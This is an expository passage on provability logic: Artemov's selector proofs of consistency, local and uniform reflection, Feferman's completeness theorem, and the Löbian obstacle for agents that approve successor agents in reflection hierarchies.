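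If T is consistent, the second case never arises, but the verifier would be just as correct if it did. For example, in the theory PA + 0 = 1, given the number that codes the one-line proof "0 = 1", the selector returns a proof that begins with 0 = 1 and concludes that this number does not code a proof of 0 = 1. A selector proof of this kind is therefore no evidence that a theory is consistent. Artemov accepts the construction as a proof of the scheme but not of consistency, because if n did code a contradiction, the selector would supply only a fake proof that it did not.

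His own selector for PA uses partial truth definitions. Tarski's theorem rules out a single truth definition for arithmetic, but for each k there is a formula Trₖ that defines truth for sentences with at most k alternating blocks of quantifiers. For each such sentence φ, PA proves Trₖ(φ) ↔ φ. Given a derivation d in PA, the selector does the following.

1. Let D be the conjunction of all the formulas in d, with "for all" in front of any free variables. Find a k large enough for Trₖ to apply to D.
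2. Prove D. (The derivation d already proves each part of it.)
3. Prove D → Trₖ(D), and conclude Trₖ(D).
4. Prove ¬Trₖ(⊥).
5. Conclude that ⊥ is not among the formulas in d, which gives A(d).

Every line of d is true in the sense of Trₖ, but ⊥ is not. The choice of k depends on d, because derivations with more complicated formulas need a larger k. Artemov observes that a single formula that worked for all derivations would let PA prove Con(PA), which Gödel's theorem rules out.

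Grobner reaches the same result in a different way. In 1952 Andrzej Mostowski showed that PA proves the consistency of every finite set of its own axioms. A derivation uses only finitely many axioms, so the selector can collect them, produce the proof that they are consistent, and extend this to a proof that the derivation does not end in ⊥. This method also works for ZF and for every extension of PA or ZF in the same language whose axioms an algorithm can recognise.

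Gadsby explains why none of these selectors yields Con(PA). A selector proof in PA is compact if PA proves that all the proofs s(n) use only axioms from some fixed finite part W of PA. PA then proves ∀n □_W φ(n), where □_W means provability from W. For each particular formula φ, PA also proves ∀n (□_W φ(n) → φ(n)), so it proves ∀n φ(n). Conversely, a proof of ∀n φ(n) uses finitely many axioms and gives a compact selector. Gödel's theorem therefore excludes exactly the compact selector proofs of PA's consistency.

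Artemov's selector is not compact, because a larger k requires more of PA's induction axioms. The two-case selector isn't compact either, because PA cannot prove that the selector's proofs all belong to one fragment. If PA is consistent, they are all calculations in one weak fragment, but PA cannot prove that the second case never arises.

### Artemov's case that PA proves its own consistency

In *Provability of Consistency*, Artemov (2026) accepts Gödel's second theorem but denies that it supports the usual conclusion that no theory the theorem covers can prove its own consistency.

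1. Consistency in Hilbert's sense concerns actual derivations, which are finite. Each has an ordinary number as its code, and a numeral names that number.
2. Con(PA) makes a stronger claim. In a model of PA, "for all n" covers every element, including the nonstandard ones, and no formula of PA singles out the standard numbers. The consistency scheme holds in every model, while Con(PA) fails in some. Adding the scheme to PA gives no new theorems, but adding Con(PA) does.
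3. To prove a series of sentences in PA is to give a selector proof of it. Hilbert himself asked for an operation on derivations and a proof that the operation always succeeds.
4. PA has a selector proof of its consistency scheme, which formalises a genuine mathematical argument that no derivation contains ⊥. So PA proves that it is consistent.

Cheng's survey *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2020) concludes that Artemov's work vindicates Hilbert's programme to some extent. Chow, in the mailing-list post *Forward* (2019), thought that logicians had long known results like Artemov's, and recalled that Michael Detlefsen had argued for the same conclusion by other means.

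Step 2 is open to a more serious objection. The nonstandard models explain why PA does not prove Con(PA), but they don't show that Con(PA) fails to express consistency. The statement that all Goodstein sequences reach 0 also fails in some nonstandard model, and nobody concludes that it isn't about Goodstein sequences. Read as ordinary arithmetic, Con(PA) means that no natural number codes a proof of ⊥, which is what Hilbert wanted to know. The verifier is also a sentence of PA that begins with "for all n", so its quantifier also ranges over nonstandard numbers in nonstandard models.

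Artemov (2025), in *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency*, uses a partial truth definition to express "the consistency scheme holds" in the language of PA as "every sentence in the scheme is true". He shows that PA proves this sentence equivalent to Con(PA), so PA does not prove that all the sentences in its consistency scheme are true. It proves only that they are all provable. To get from provability to truth for all of them at once, it would need a form of the soundness scheme.

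Step 4 led to an exchange between Heck and Artemov in 2019. Heck had shown that a weak fragment of PA proves ∀n □A(n) for every theory with a little arithmetic, consistent or not. Artemov replied on the same mailing list that he had considered this formula only in order to reject it, and that his proposal was the informal consistency proof together with its formalisation. Heck answered that the informal proof is just the informal counterpart of the same formula, and that a weak theory can formalise it as a proof of that formula.

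In his later papers, Artemov separates the two parts of his method more sharply. The first is a sound mathematical argument that T is consistent. The second is a formalisation, which serves only to certify that the argument uses no assumptions from outside T. An inconsistent theory fails the first part because no sound argument for its consistency exists. Artemov adds that the usual reading of Gödel's theorem also depends on an informal judgement. PA proves some formulas that resemble consistency statements. One of them uses J. Barkley Rosser's definition of proof, under which p counts as a proof of φ only if no smaller number codes a proof of ¬φ. Logicians disregard such formulas because they judge that the formulas do not express consistency.

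This reply is fair, but it relies entirely on the informal argument to distinguish good theories from bad ones. The formal part would succeed for an inconsistent theory even with Artemov's better selector. Step 2 of that selector gets the proof of D from d itself. If d were a derivation of ⊥ in some extension of PA, ⊥ would be one of the parts of D, and the selector would still return a formally correct proof that d does not contain ⊥. Similarly, Grobner's theorem about extensions of PA does not require them to be consistent, so it applies to PA + 0 = 1.

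We reject PA + 0 = 1 because one of its axioms is false. An agent that could judge that all its own axioms are true, and conclude that everything it derives from them is true, would already have uniform self-trust and would not need the selector. Artemov says that the value of such a consistency proof depends on how much we trust T.

### Which theories a selector proof can reach

A theory can also have a selector proof of the consistency scheme of a different theory W. Here the selector has to produce proofs in T that n does not code a proof of ⊥ in W. A finite calculation decides each of these statements, so the equivalence from the discussion of reflective coherence applies, and we obtain a criterion that Gadsby credits to Aleksandar Ignjatović:

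*T has a selector proof of the consistency of W if and only if T ⊢ Con(T) → Con(W).*

In other words, T has to prove that if T is consistent, so is W. Logicians call this relative consistency and were studying it long before anyone defined selector proofs.

The criterion implies that PA cannot give a selector proof of the consistency of PA + Con(PA). Otherwise PA would prove Con(PA) → Con(PA + Con(PA)). Since PA + Con(PA) has Con(PA) as an axiom, it would then prove its own consistency and so be inconsistent. Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire each pointed out this limit to Artemov in 2019. Anyone who trusts PA will readily accept Con(PA) too, but PA cannot give a selector proof that adding it is safe.

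PA + Con(PA) has a selector proof of its own consistency scheme. Some theories of this kind have a very simple selector. Let PA₀ be PA, let each PAᵢ₊₁ be PAᵢ + Con(PAᵢ), and let PA^ω contain the axioms of all of them. A derivation in PA^ω uses finitely many axioms, so it is a derivation in some PAₙ. But Con(PAₙ) is an axiom of PA^ω, so the derivation does not end in ⊥. In 2021 Moshe Vardi asked what was wrong with this argument as a proof in PA^ω that PA^ω is consistent, and Artemov answered that nothing was. The argument is a selector proof, but PA^ω still does not prove Con(PA^ω).

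PA has selector proofs of consistency for some theories stronger than itself. The slow consistency statement for PA asserts the consistency of larger and larger fragments of PA, but only as far as a very fast-growing function F has values. F has a value for every ordinary number, but PA cannot prove this, so the statement is weaker in PA than Con(PA). In *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency*, Freund and Pakhomov (2017) construct a selector from which it follows that PA plus slow consistency is consistent if PA is. Gadsby finds a similar boundary for statements that a computation always finishes. PA has a selector proof that F(x) has a value for every x, but none that F(F(x)) does.

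The criterion also admits a theory that is consistent but wrong. PA can formalise the proof of Gödel's second theorem, so it proves Con(PA) → Con(PA + ¬Con(PA)). By the criterion, PA therefore has a selector proof of the consistency of PA + ¬Con(PA), a theory that includes the false axiom that PA is inconsistent.

Stacking selectors does not extend their range because, as Gadsby notes, one selector is enough. Suppose T proves that, for every n, s(n) codes a proof that r(n) codes a proof of φ(n). Then T proves ∀n □Prf(r(n), φ(n)). T also proves that explicit reflection is provable for every number, including r(n), so it proves ∀n □φ(n).

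### The length of the proofs

An agent without a proof of Con(T) can still try to prove that T has no short contradictions. Let Con(T, n) be the statement that no proof of ⊥ in T has length n, counted in symbols. If T is consistent, each of these statements is provable, but the number of strings to check grows exponentially with n, so a proof by checking each one would soon be too long to write out.

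In 1979 Harvey Friedman proved that the shortest proof of Con(T, n) in T has length at least n^ε for some fixed ε > 0, and he asked whether proofs of polynomial length exist. Pavel Pudlák showed that they do. Such proofs are possible because partial truth definitions let a single argument in T cover all candidate proofs of a given length. Pudlák's survey *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016) reports a better lower bound, of order n/(log n)², for systems in which a proof may name an object once it has shown that the object exists.

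The lower bound comes from a finite version of Gödel's argument, which uses a sentence stating that it itself has no proof of length at most n. *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) shows how the bound implies the second incompleteness theorem. If T proved "for all n, Con(T, n)", we could prove any instance by substituting the numeral for n. In binary notation this numeral has about log n digits, so the proofs would have length of order log n, which is below the lower bound of n^ε when n is large.

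An agent that had the general claim could double n by adding a fixed number of symbols to its proof. Without the general claim, the length of the proof has to grow at least as fast as a power of n, and the agent needs a new proof each time it has to cover longer derivations.

The proofs probably have to be much longer when a theory proves instances of a stronger theory's consistency. Pudlák conjectures that T has no polynomial-length proofs of Con(T + Con(T), n), and more generally that a theory S has none of Con(T, n) if S is sufficiently weaker than T. A proof of the more general conjecture would show that P ≠ NP. However, Freund and Pakhomov show that PA has polynomial-length proofs of the corresponding statements for PA plus slow consistency.

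*The Consistency of Arithmetic* (Chow, 2018) considers a person who accepts only a weak theory and cares only about proofs short enough to write down. If the conjectures hold, any proof we can show her will rule out only contradictions much shorter than the proof, so she may reasonably keep searching for longer contradictions. A parent that wanted to certify a stronger successor up to some length would be in the same position.

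### Acting on a proof that the parent has not seen

Artemov claims that his result removes a supposed logical barrier to self-verifying theorem provers and artificial intelligence. He holds that formal systems can verify their own actual derivations, and that the remaining problems are engineering, alignment and formal verification. But the parent agent in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's work has to approve its successor before any derivation exists, so it needs the statement "for every b, □ok(b) → ok(b)".

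A selector proof of consistency does not supply this line, because consistency is too weak. Like PA, the theory PA + ¬Con(PA) has a selector proof of its own consistency scheme, but an agent that uses PA + ¬Con(PA) will still switch on the machine and wait for the bell.

Explicit reflection is closer to what the parent needs. T proves that every instance of it is provable, and a selector can produce the proofs. But if the successor sends a correct proof p of ok(b), the selector's output is only p with a line added, so the parent could just read p instead. If the parent knows only that some such p exists, it can reason in T as follows.

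1. There is a p with Prf(p, ok(b)).
2. □Prf(p, ok(b)), because a calculation verifies it.
3. □(Prf(p, ok(b)) → ok(b)), from the selector.
4. □ok(b), from 2 and 3.

Line 4 is no stronger than line 1. To act on it, the parent would have to remove the box, which Löb's theorem blocks.

Selector proofs add no theorems to T, a point Artemov stresses in answering whether PA with selector proofs is a stronger theory than PA. The proof criterion requires a proof in T of one particular sentence about the successor, so if T does not prove that sentence, a cleverer selector won't help.

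We could instead let the parent build a successor whenever it has a selector proof of all the implications Prf(p, ok(b)) → ok(b). The parent could then build any successor that shares its theory, however bad that theory was, because every theory with enough arithmetic has such a selector proof for itself, including PA + ¬Con(PA) and PA + 0 = 1.

The agent could also have a rule for inferring ∀n φ(n) from a selector proof of φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on. With the two-case selector, this rule immediately gives Con(T), so it fails for the same reason as reflective coherence. Artemov does not propose this rule, and he distinguishes selector proofs from a similar rule that Joseph Shoenfield studied in 1959, which does make PA stronger.

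Selectors can fail even when the parent receives an actual proof, if the successor sends a proof p that φ is provable instead of a proof of φ. If T is sound, T proves each implication "if p codes a proof of □φ, then φ", as Nogina showed. But Gadsby shows that T has no selector proof of this series when φ is ⊥, because such a proof would give T a selector proof of the consistency of T + Con(T). The parent could accept each such message after examining it, but could not prove in advance that it would always be able to.

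## Local and uniform reflection, and how far repeating them leads

A parent that reasons in T cannot prove beforehand that its successor's proofs in T have true conclusions. A parent that reasons in a stronger theory can take this as an axiom if its successor reasons only in T. Logicians write the axiom in two ways. Kolmakov (2019), in *Local reflection, definable elements and 1-provability*, defines them as follows, where the box means provability in T.

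- Local reflection for T: □φ → φ, with one axiom for each sentence φ.
- Uniform reflection for T: ∀x (□φ(x) → φ(x)), with one axiom for each formula φ(x).

Local reflection is the soundness scheme for T, which a larger theory takes as axioms. If T is sound, all the axioms of local and uniform reflection are true.

### Which numbers local reflection covers

Local reflection contains □φ(0) → φ(0), □φ(1) → φ(1) and so on as separate axioms. It also covers any number that a Σ1 formula singles out. For example, if a program S halts, the formula "x is the output of S" singles out one number, even if nobody has run S. Let δ be such a formula and x the number that satisfies it, and suppose T proves φ(x).

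1. T proves δ(x), because δ(x) is a true Σ1 sentence.
2. So T proves the sentence "some u satisfies both δ and φ".
3. By local reflection, this sentence is true. Only x satisfies δ, so φ(x) holds.

Kolmakov shows that local reflection for Σ1 sentences is equivalent to uniform reflection for Σ1 formulas, restricted to numbers that have a Σ1 definition, and that the same holds for more complicated sentences. If we allow definitions of any complexity, we get full uniform reflection, because if φ fails anywhere, the least number at which it fails can be defined as the x such that φ fails at x and holds at every smaller number.

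Local reflection is therefore enough for some parents. Suppose the successor reasons in T, takes no input and makes a single choice. Its choice is the output of a program that the parent can read, so "the successor's choice is acceptable" is one sentence. If the successor chooses anything, T proves this sentence, and the parent can conclude that it is true. But if the choice depends on an input n that the parent cannot specify, or if the successor goes on making choices forever, the parent needs a claim about every n, which is an instance of uniform reflection.

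### The formalised ω-rule

The ω-rule allows us to infer ∀n φ(n) from the infinitely many premises φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on. No finite proof can use it. Schmerl (1982), in *Iterated reflection principles and the ω-rule*, notes that logicians have sometimes understood uniform reflection as a "formalized ω-rule", which replaces the infinitely many premises with the single statement that they are all provable:

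∀n □φ(n) → ∀n φ(n).

Uniform reflection implies this scheme. To prove the converse, we apply the scheme to explicit reflection. Even a weak theory of arithmetic proves line 1 below.

1. ∀p ∀x □(Prf(p, φ(x)) → φ(x)) (explicit reflection is provable in every case)
2. ∀p ∀x (Prf(p, φ(x)) → φ(x)) (from 1 by the scheme, with one number coding both p and x)
3. ∀x (if some p codes a proof of φ(x), then φ(x)) (from 2, since p does not occur in φ)

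Line 3 is uniform reflection. The two schemes are therefore equivalent.

Line 1 is a theorem, so we do not need the full implication. It is enough for the larger theory to prove ∀n φ(n) whenever it proves ∀n □φ(n). This rule is reflectively coherent quantified belief with two theories in place of one. Weaver showed that a theory that satisfied the rule for its own proofs would prove its own consistency. By the derivation above, it would also prove uniform reflection for itself.

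Uniform reflection for PA also proves that all Goodstein sequences reach 0, because PA already proves that each case is provable.

### Local reflection and true Π1 sentences

Solomon Feferman showed in 1962 that local reflection adds only a limited kind of information. Frittaion (2024), in *Iterating reflection over intuitionistic arithmetic*, repeats the argument, which starts from an arbitrary axiom □φ → φ.

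- If T proves φ, then T already proves □φ → φ.
- If T does not prove φ, then ¬□φ is true, and it implies □φ → φ. The sentence ¬□φ is Π1, because it states that no number codes a proof of φ.

Everything that follows from T with local reflection therefore follows from T with some true Π1 sentences, so a reasoner that already had all the true Π1 sentences would gain nothing from local reflection. The scheme is still not trivial, because no algorithm decides in general which case applies to a given φ.

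For Π1 sentences, the local and uniform schemes are both equivalent to Con(T). T can refute any false Π1 sentence by calculation, so if T is consistent, it proves none of them. The two schemes first differ on Σ1 sentences.

### Why no list of simple truths gives uniform reflection

Georg Kreisel and Azriel Lévy proved in 1968 that no set of sentences of bounded complexity can replace uniform reflection. Let X be any set of sentences, each with at most k alternating blocks of quantifiers, for some fixed k. If T + X is consistent, it does not prove uniform reflection for T. An algorithm need not be able to list X, so X may contain every true sentence of that complexity. This result, which Quinsey (1980) calls the essential unboundedness theorem in *Some Problems in Logic*, has a short proof.

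1. Suppose T + X proves uniform reflection for T. With a partial truth definition, we can write a single sentence R: "every sentence with at most k + 1 blocks that T proves is true". R follows from uniform reflection, so T + X proves R.
2. The proof of R uses only finitely many members of X. Let σ be their conjunction, so that T + σ proves R. The sentence σ is equivalent to one with at most k + 1 blocks, and so is its negation.
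3. By R, T + σ proves □¬σ → ¬σ. It also proves σ, so it proves ¬□¬σ.
4. But ¬□¬σ states that T + σ is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, T + σ is inconsistent, and therefore so is T + X.

The order of the steps matters because we had to write R down before we knew which σ the proof would use. Local reflection contains □¬σ → ¬σ for every σ, but it does not contain R.

Let T be sound and let X be the set of true Π1 sentences. A conjunction of Π1 sentences is equivalent to a Π1 sentence, and its negation to a Σ1 sentence. The proof then shows that T + X does not prove "every Σ1 sentence that T proves is true", which is equivalent to the 1-consistency of T. Everything provable by local reflection follows from T + X, so local reflection does not prove this sentence either. An agent with local reflection can therefore accept each Σ1 conclusion of T, using a separate axiom for each, but cannot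 prove that all such conclusions are true.

### Uniform reflection as induction up to ε₀

Kreisel and Lévy also showed that, over PA, uniform reflection for PA is equivalent to transfinite induction up to ε₀ for all arithmetical formulas.

Uniform reflection for PA gives induction up to ε₀. For each fixed ordinal α below ε₀, PA proves induction for φ up to α. These proofs can be constructed mechanically, so PA also proves that for every α below ε₀, induction for φ up to α is provable in PA. By uniform reflection, induction for φ then holds up to every α below ε₀, and therefore up to ε₀ itself.

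For the other direction, *A note on fragments of uniform reflection in second order arithmetic* (2022) describes the standard method, which uses infinite proofs.

1. Take a PA proof of φ(n) and rewrite it as an infinite tree in which the ω-rule replaces the induction axioms.
2. Remove all cuts, which are steps that prove a lemma and then use it to reach a conclusion that does not contain it. The tree becomes taller, but an ordinal below ε₀ still measures its height.
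3. Without cuts, every formula in the tree is a part of φ(n), apart from the choice of numerals. A single partial truth definition therefore covers them all.
4. Prove by induction on height that every line of the tree is true. The last line is φ(n).

Step 2 is needed because different PA proofs of instances of φ may use lemmas of any complexity, and no arithmetical truth definition covers all of them.

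Local reflection gives a much smaller part of this induction. According to *A mathematical commitment without computational strength* (2020), local reflection for Σ2 sentences is equivalent over PA to induction up to ε₀ for Π1 formulas with no free variable except the induction variable. Suppose such a formula ψ fails at some α below ε₀. A calculation verifies the failure, so PA proves ¬ψ(α). PA also proves induction up to α, so it proves that there is a least ordinal at which ψ fails. This is a Σ2 sentence, so by local reflection it is true.

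### Local reflection measured in consistency statements

By Goryachev's theorem, T with local reflection proves exactly the same Π1 sentences as T with all of the consistency statements Con¹(T), Con²(T), Con³(T) and so on. Here Con¹(T) is Con(T), and Conⁿ⁺¹(T) is the statement that T + Conⁿ(T) is consistent. If T is PA, the theory with all of these consistency statements is PA^ω, for which Vardi proposed his selector.

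Local reflection proves each of the consistency statements. The axiom for ⊥ gives ¬□⊥, which is Con¹(T). The axiom for □⊥ is □□⊥ → □⊥, which together with ¬□⊥ gives ¬□□⊥. This is equivalent to Con²(T), and the later statements follow in the same way.

Conversely, suppose a proof of a Π1 sentence γ uses the local reflection axioms for the sentences φ₁ to φₖ. We reason in T and assume ¬γ.

1. One of the k axioms must be false, say the one for φ₁. Then □φ₁ holds and φ₁ does not.
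2. Since ¬γ is Σ1, T proves ¬γ. T also proves φ₁.
3. So T proves that one of the k axioms is false, and that it is not the one for φ₁.
4. Repeat the argument inside the box. Each round adds a box and excludes another axiom. After k rounds no axiom is left, and we have ⊥ behind k boxes.

Therefore ¬γ implies that Conᵏ(T) is false, so T + Conᵏ(T) proves γ. For proving Π1 theorems, each axiom of local reflection is no stronger than one further statement of consistency.

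In *On the conservation results for local reflection principles*, Kogure and Kurahashi (2024) eliminate axioms in a similar way to give a short proof of a theorem of Lev Beklemishev. If T with local reflection proves a Σ1 sentence, then T needs only the axioms □φ → φ for Σ1 sentences φ to prove it. The same is true of Σ2, Π2 and every higher class, but not of Π1, because local reflection for Π1 sentences is equivalent to Con(T), whereas the full scheme also proves Con²(T).

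### Repeating reflection along the ordinals

After adding reflection for T, we can add reflection for the resulting theory, and continue. Ordinals number the steps. After 0, 1, 2 and so on comes ω, then ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on up to ω·2, and much later ω², ω^ω and ε₀. Each ordinal other than 0 is either the successor of another, like ω + 1, or a limit of smaller ones, like ω. The theories are:

- T(0) = T;
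- T(α + 1) = T(α) with reflection for T(α);
- T(λ), for a limit λ, contains the axioms of every T(α) with α smaller than λ.

There is one such hierarchy for consistency, one for local reflection and one for uniform reflection. Beklemishev showed that repeating local reflection α times gives the same Π1 theorems as repeating consistency ω^α times. The case α = 1 is Goryachev's theorem, and two rounds of local reflection correspond to ω² rounds of consistency. At ε₀, both hierarchies give the same Π1 theorems after the same number of rounds, because ω^ε₀ = ε₀. Beklemishev's result requires a natural way of writing the ordinals in arithmetic.

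This condition is necessary because an arithmetical axiom cannot refer to an ordinal directly. To write "T(ω) is consistent", we need a program that lists the axioms of T(ω), and many programs list the same axioms. Stephen Kleene's system O makes the choice explicit by using numbers as notations:

- 0 is the notation for the ordinal 0;
- if d is a notation for α, then 2^d is a notation for α + 1;
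- if program e lists notations for larger and larger ordinals, each building on the one before, then 3·5^e is a notation for their limit.

Every finite ordinal has exactly one notation, but ω has infinitely many.

### Turing's completeness theorem

Alan Turing studied these hierarchies in his doctoral work, published in 1939. He proved that for every true Π1 sentence, however difficult, there is a notation for ω + 1 at which repeatedly adding consistency statements proves the sentence.

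Aaronson's *What Alan T. did for his PhD* gives the proof in terms of programs. Let M be a program that never halts. We construct a theory that proves M never halts, using a program P that lists the theory's axioms.

1. P outputs the axioms of T.
2. Then, for t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, P checks whether M halts within t steps. If not, P outputs "T(t) is consistent". If so, P outputs "the theory whose axioms P lists is consistent".

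P refers to its own code, which the recursion theorem permits. If M halted, P's theory would have its own consistency as an axiom, so it would be inconsistent by Gödel's second theorem. T can prove this implication, so adding the statement that P's theory is consistent gives a proof that M never halts. M in fact never halts, so P lists exactly the axioms of T(ω), and the extended theory is a version of T(ω + 1).

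This proof does not depend on the consistency statements for T(0), T(1) and so on. In reply to a reader, Aaronson agrees that P could just as well output a plain falsehood once M halts. Walsh (2021) explains in *On the hierarchy of natural theories* that an odd description of the axioms, which becomes available at step ω + 1, encodes the truth of the sentence. Turing saw this himself and wrote that the theorem "as usual is of no value".

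### Feferman's completeness theorem

Turing conjectured that repeated local reflection would prove every arithmetical truth, but Feferman refuted this in 1962. For every notation in O, the theory at that level proves only what T proves with the help of true Π1 sentences. The same two cases as before show that each added axiom, "if T(α) proves φ, then φ", follows from T and true Π1 sentences. If T(α) proves φ, then φ follows from them by induction. If it does not, the statement that T(α) does not prove φ is a true Π1 sentence, and it implies the axiom.

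Together with Kreisel and Lévy's theorem, this means that if T is sound, no number of rounds of local reflection, finite or transfinite, gives even one round of uniform reflection. An agent can accept T sentence by sentence, then do the same for each enlarged theory through all the notations in O, without ever proving that every Σ1 theorem of T is true.

Repeated uniform reflection proves every arithmetical truth. Feferman's proof relies on Joseph Shoenfield's result that every true arithmetical sentence has an infinite proof in which a program supplies the premises for each use of the ω-rule. *Reducing ω-model reflection to iterated syntactic reflection* (2021) describes how Feferman simulated these uses by repeating uniform reflection along a carefully chosen notation.

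*Feferman's completeness theorem* (Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger, 2024) gives simpler proofs. One repeats reflection along a computable linear ordering L instead of a notation in O. PA must prove that L is a linear ordering, but it need not prove that L is a well-ordering (one with no infinite descending sequences). The proof has three steps.

1. For each arithmetical sentence φ, construct an ordering L that is a well-ordering if and only if φ is true. A theory called ACA₀, which adds sets of numbers to PA without adding arithmetical theorems, proves this equivalence.
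2. Show that PA with induction along L proves φ. (PA cannot state that L is a well-ordering, but induction along L for all arithmetical formulas has the same arithmetical consequences in this setting.)
3. Show that repeating uniform reflection along L, with one more element on top, proves induction along L.

Löb's theorem, which blocks the parent's argument, is the main tool in step 3. Let θ be the statement that, for any such ordering, the theory at position a proves induction up to every position b below a. We reason in PA and assume that θ is provable. Then PA proves that, for every c below b, the theory at b proves induction up to c. The theory at a has uniform reflection for the theory at b, so it proves that induction holds up to every c below b, and therefore up to b. This establishes θ from the assumption that θ is provable, so PA proves θ by Löb's theorem.

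Pakhomov and colleagues also determine how long the ordering has to be. Two elements are enough for a true Π1 sentence, and length ω + 1 is enough for a true Π3 sentence. In general, length ω^n + 1 is enough for every true sentence with 2n + 1 alternating blocks of quantifiers, beginning with "for all". This bound is sharp, because for each n ≥ 1 some true Π2n sentence has no proof along any ordering of length ω^n or less. With Kleene's notations their bound is ω^(n+1) + 1, so ordinals below ω^ω are enough for all arithmetical truths, and no smaller bound is. They give the bound from Feferman's construction as ω^(ω^(ω+1)).

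### Why the completeness theorems give no method

Suppose an agent wants to know whether φ is true. It can compute the ordering L from φ and write down the axioms of the theory that repeats uniform reflection along L. By Feferman's theorem, this theory proves φ if φ is true.

The theory built on L also proves φ if φ is false, because steps 2 and 3 of the proof don't depend on L being a well-ordering. The agent could construct a second ordering from ¬φ in the same way and get a theory that proves ¬φ. Exactly one of the two orderings is a well-ordering, and only the theory built on that one is trustworthy. To find out which one it is, the agent would have to find out whether φ is true.

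Pakhomov and colleagues make this exact. For a Π(2n+1) sentence φ, they construct an ordering L that has length ω^n if φ is true. If φ is false, L contains a copy of the rational numbers and so has infinite descending sequences. PA proves that L is a linear ordering in either case. PA with induction along L has the same theorems as PA + φ, so accepting the induction amounts to accepting φ as an axiom.

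A path through O fixes the notations before any particular φ comes up. It selects one notation for each ordinal that has one, with later notations building on earlier ones. Feferman proved that repeating uniform reflection along some paths proves every arithmetical truth. But Walsh points out that identifying such a path is harder than identifying the set of arithmetical truths. Feferman and Clifford Spector showed that repeating it along other paths leaves some true Π1 sentences unproved, as Aaronson reports.

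The remaining option is to use only natural notations, such as the usual way of writing ordinals below ε₀ as sums of powers of ω. Nobody has a precise definition of "natural", but in practice these notations have no answers hidden in them, so the number of rounds measures a theory's strength. On Beklemishev's scale, which counts rounds of consistency over a weak theory of arithmetic, PA has the value ε₀ and PA + Con(PA) the value ε₀·2. An agent that climbs such a hierarchy gets new theorems at each level but may never reach the one it needs.

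### Chains of agents in the hierarchy

If we fix a natural notation and use uniform reflection at each step, an agent at level α, which reasons in T(α), can complete the Löbian argument for a successor at any lower level β. This is because T(α) contains the axioms "for every b, if T(β) proves ok(b), then ok(b)". These axioms also cover the successor's decisions to build further agents, since they imply that building a third agent is acceptable if the successor finds a proof of this in T(β).

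The agent cannot use this argument for a successor at its own level or a higher one. T(α) proves that the theory of any such successor includes T(α), so if it proved uniform reflection for that theory, it would prove its own consistency. Therefore every successor has a lower level than its parent. Ordinals have no infinite descending sequences, so every chain of agents in the hierarchy ends. LessWrong's *Tiling agents* describes the aim as an agent that builds similar or slightly better versions of itself, which do the same in turn.

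An agent at level ω has a theory that contains uniform reflection for T(0), T(1), T(2) and so on, so it can approve a successor at any finite level, but it has to choose one. Suppose it chooses level 3, and each later agent chooses a successor one level below its own.

| Agent | Level | Levels it can approve |
|---|---|---|
| First | ω | any finite level |
| Second | 3 | 0, 1, 2 |
| Third | 2 | 0, 1 |
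| Fourth | 1 | 0 |
| Fifth | 0 | none |

If the first agent chooses level n, the chain has at most n + 2 agents. No single bound on the length holds for every choice of n.

The first agent might prefer to leave the choice of n to its successor, which may learn later how many generations the task requires. To do so, the first agent would need the statement "for every n, what T(n) proves about the successor's actions is true". T(ω) proves each case, but not the general statement. It cannot even prove "for every n, T(n) is consistent", because such a proof would use finitely many axioms, all of which belong to some T(k), and T(k) would then prove its own consistency.

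An agent at level ω + 1 can leave the choice open. It has uniform reflection for T(ω) and can prove that T(ω) includes every T(n), so for each formula φ(x), it can prove that every instance provable in any T(n) is true. *A Note on Iterated Consistency and Infinite Proofs* (2017) describes the same delay in the consistency hierarchy. We can define a limit level to contain either a separate consistency axiom for each lower level or one general axiom for all of them. The two definitions differ by one step, because the separate axioms give the general one at the next level.

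Starting at a higher level gives more opportunities to extend the chain. From level ω·2, the first agent chooses some level ω + n, and the chain can take n steps down to level ω. The agent there chooses a finite level m, and at most m + 1 agents follow. The whole chain has at most n + m + 3 agents, and no agent has to choose m until the chain reaches ω.

The later agents in a chain are also weaker reasoners. A parent can partly compensate by giving its successor some of its own theorems as extra axioms. If the parent has proved σ and has uniform reflection for T(β), it can also trust T(β) + σ, because any proof of φ(x) in that theory gives a proof of σ → φ(x) in T(β). But by Kreisel and Lévy's theorem, adding sentences of bounded complexity to T(β) cannot make it as strong as the level above it unless the result is inconsistent.

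## Endless chains of successors, each trusting the next

Chains of agents in the reflection hierarchy end because each successor has a lower ordinal level than its parent. But a parent's theory does not have to come from this hierarchy. A chain could go on forever if there were theories T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, each containing PA and proving that the next one is sound. An agent reasoning in Tₙ could then approve a successor reasoning in Tₙ₊₁, for every n.

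The theories cannot form a cycle. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, point out that a cycle would contradict Gödel's second theorem even if each theory proved only the next one's consistency. Suppose T₀ proves Con(T₁) and T₁ proves Con(T₀). T₀ can verify that T₁ proves Con(T₀), which is a Π1 sentence. A consistent theory proves no false Π1 sentences, so T₀ can conclude Con(T₀) and is therefore inconsistent.

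### Why the naive definition collapses

The obvious way to define an endless chain is to let Tₙ consist of PA and uniform reflection for Tₙ₊₁:

Tₙ = PA + "for every x, if Tₙ₊₁ proves φ(x), then φ(x)", with one axiom for each formula φ(x).

This definition has no starting point, because T₀ depends on T₁, which depends on T₂, and so on. Theories that satisfy it still exist, because the diagonal lemma gives a single formula with a variable n that describes the axioms of all the theories at once. However, they are all inconsistent, by a lemma about chains in general that I will call the collapse lemma.

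*Let B be a theory that contains PA, and let a program list theories U₀, U₁, U₂ and so on. If B proves "for every n, Uₙ contains B and proves Con(Uₙ₊₁)", then B proves that every Uₙ is inconsistent.*

The proof uses Löb's theorem. Let χ be the sentence "every Uₙ is inconsistent". We reason in B and assume that B proves χ.

1. Let n be any number. Since Uₙ contains B, it proves χ, and in particular it proves that Uₙ₊₁ is inconsistent.
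2. Uₙ also proves Con(Uₙ₊₁), so Uₙ is inconsistent.
3. Since n was arbitrary, χ holds.

So B proves "if B proves χ, then χ", and by Löb's theorem B proves χ. If B is sound, every Uₙ is inconsistent.

For the naive definition, we take B to be PA. PA proves directly from the definition that every Tₙ contains PA and proves Con(Tₙ₊₁). Therefore, every Tₙ is inconsistent.

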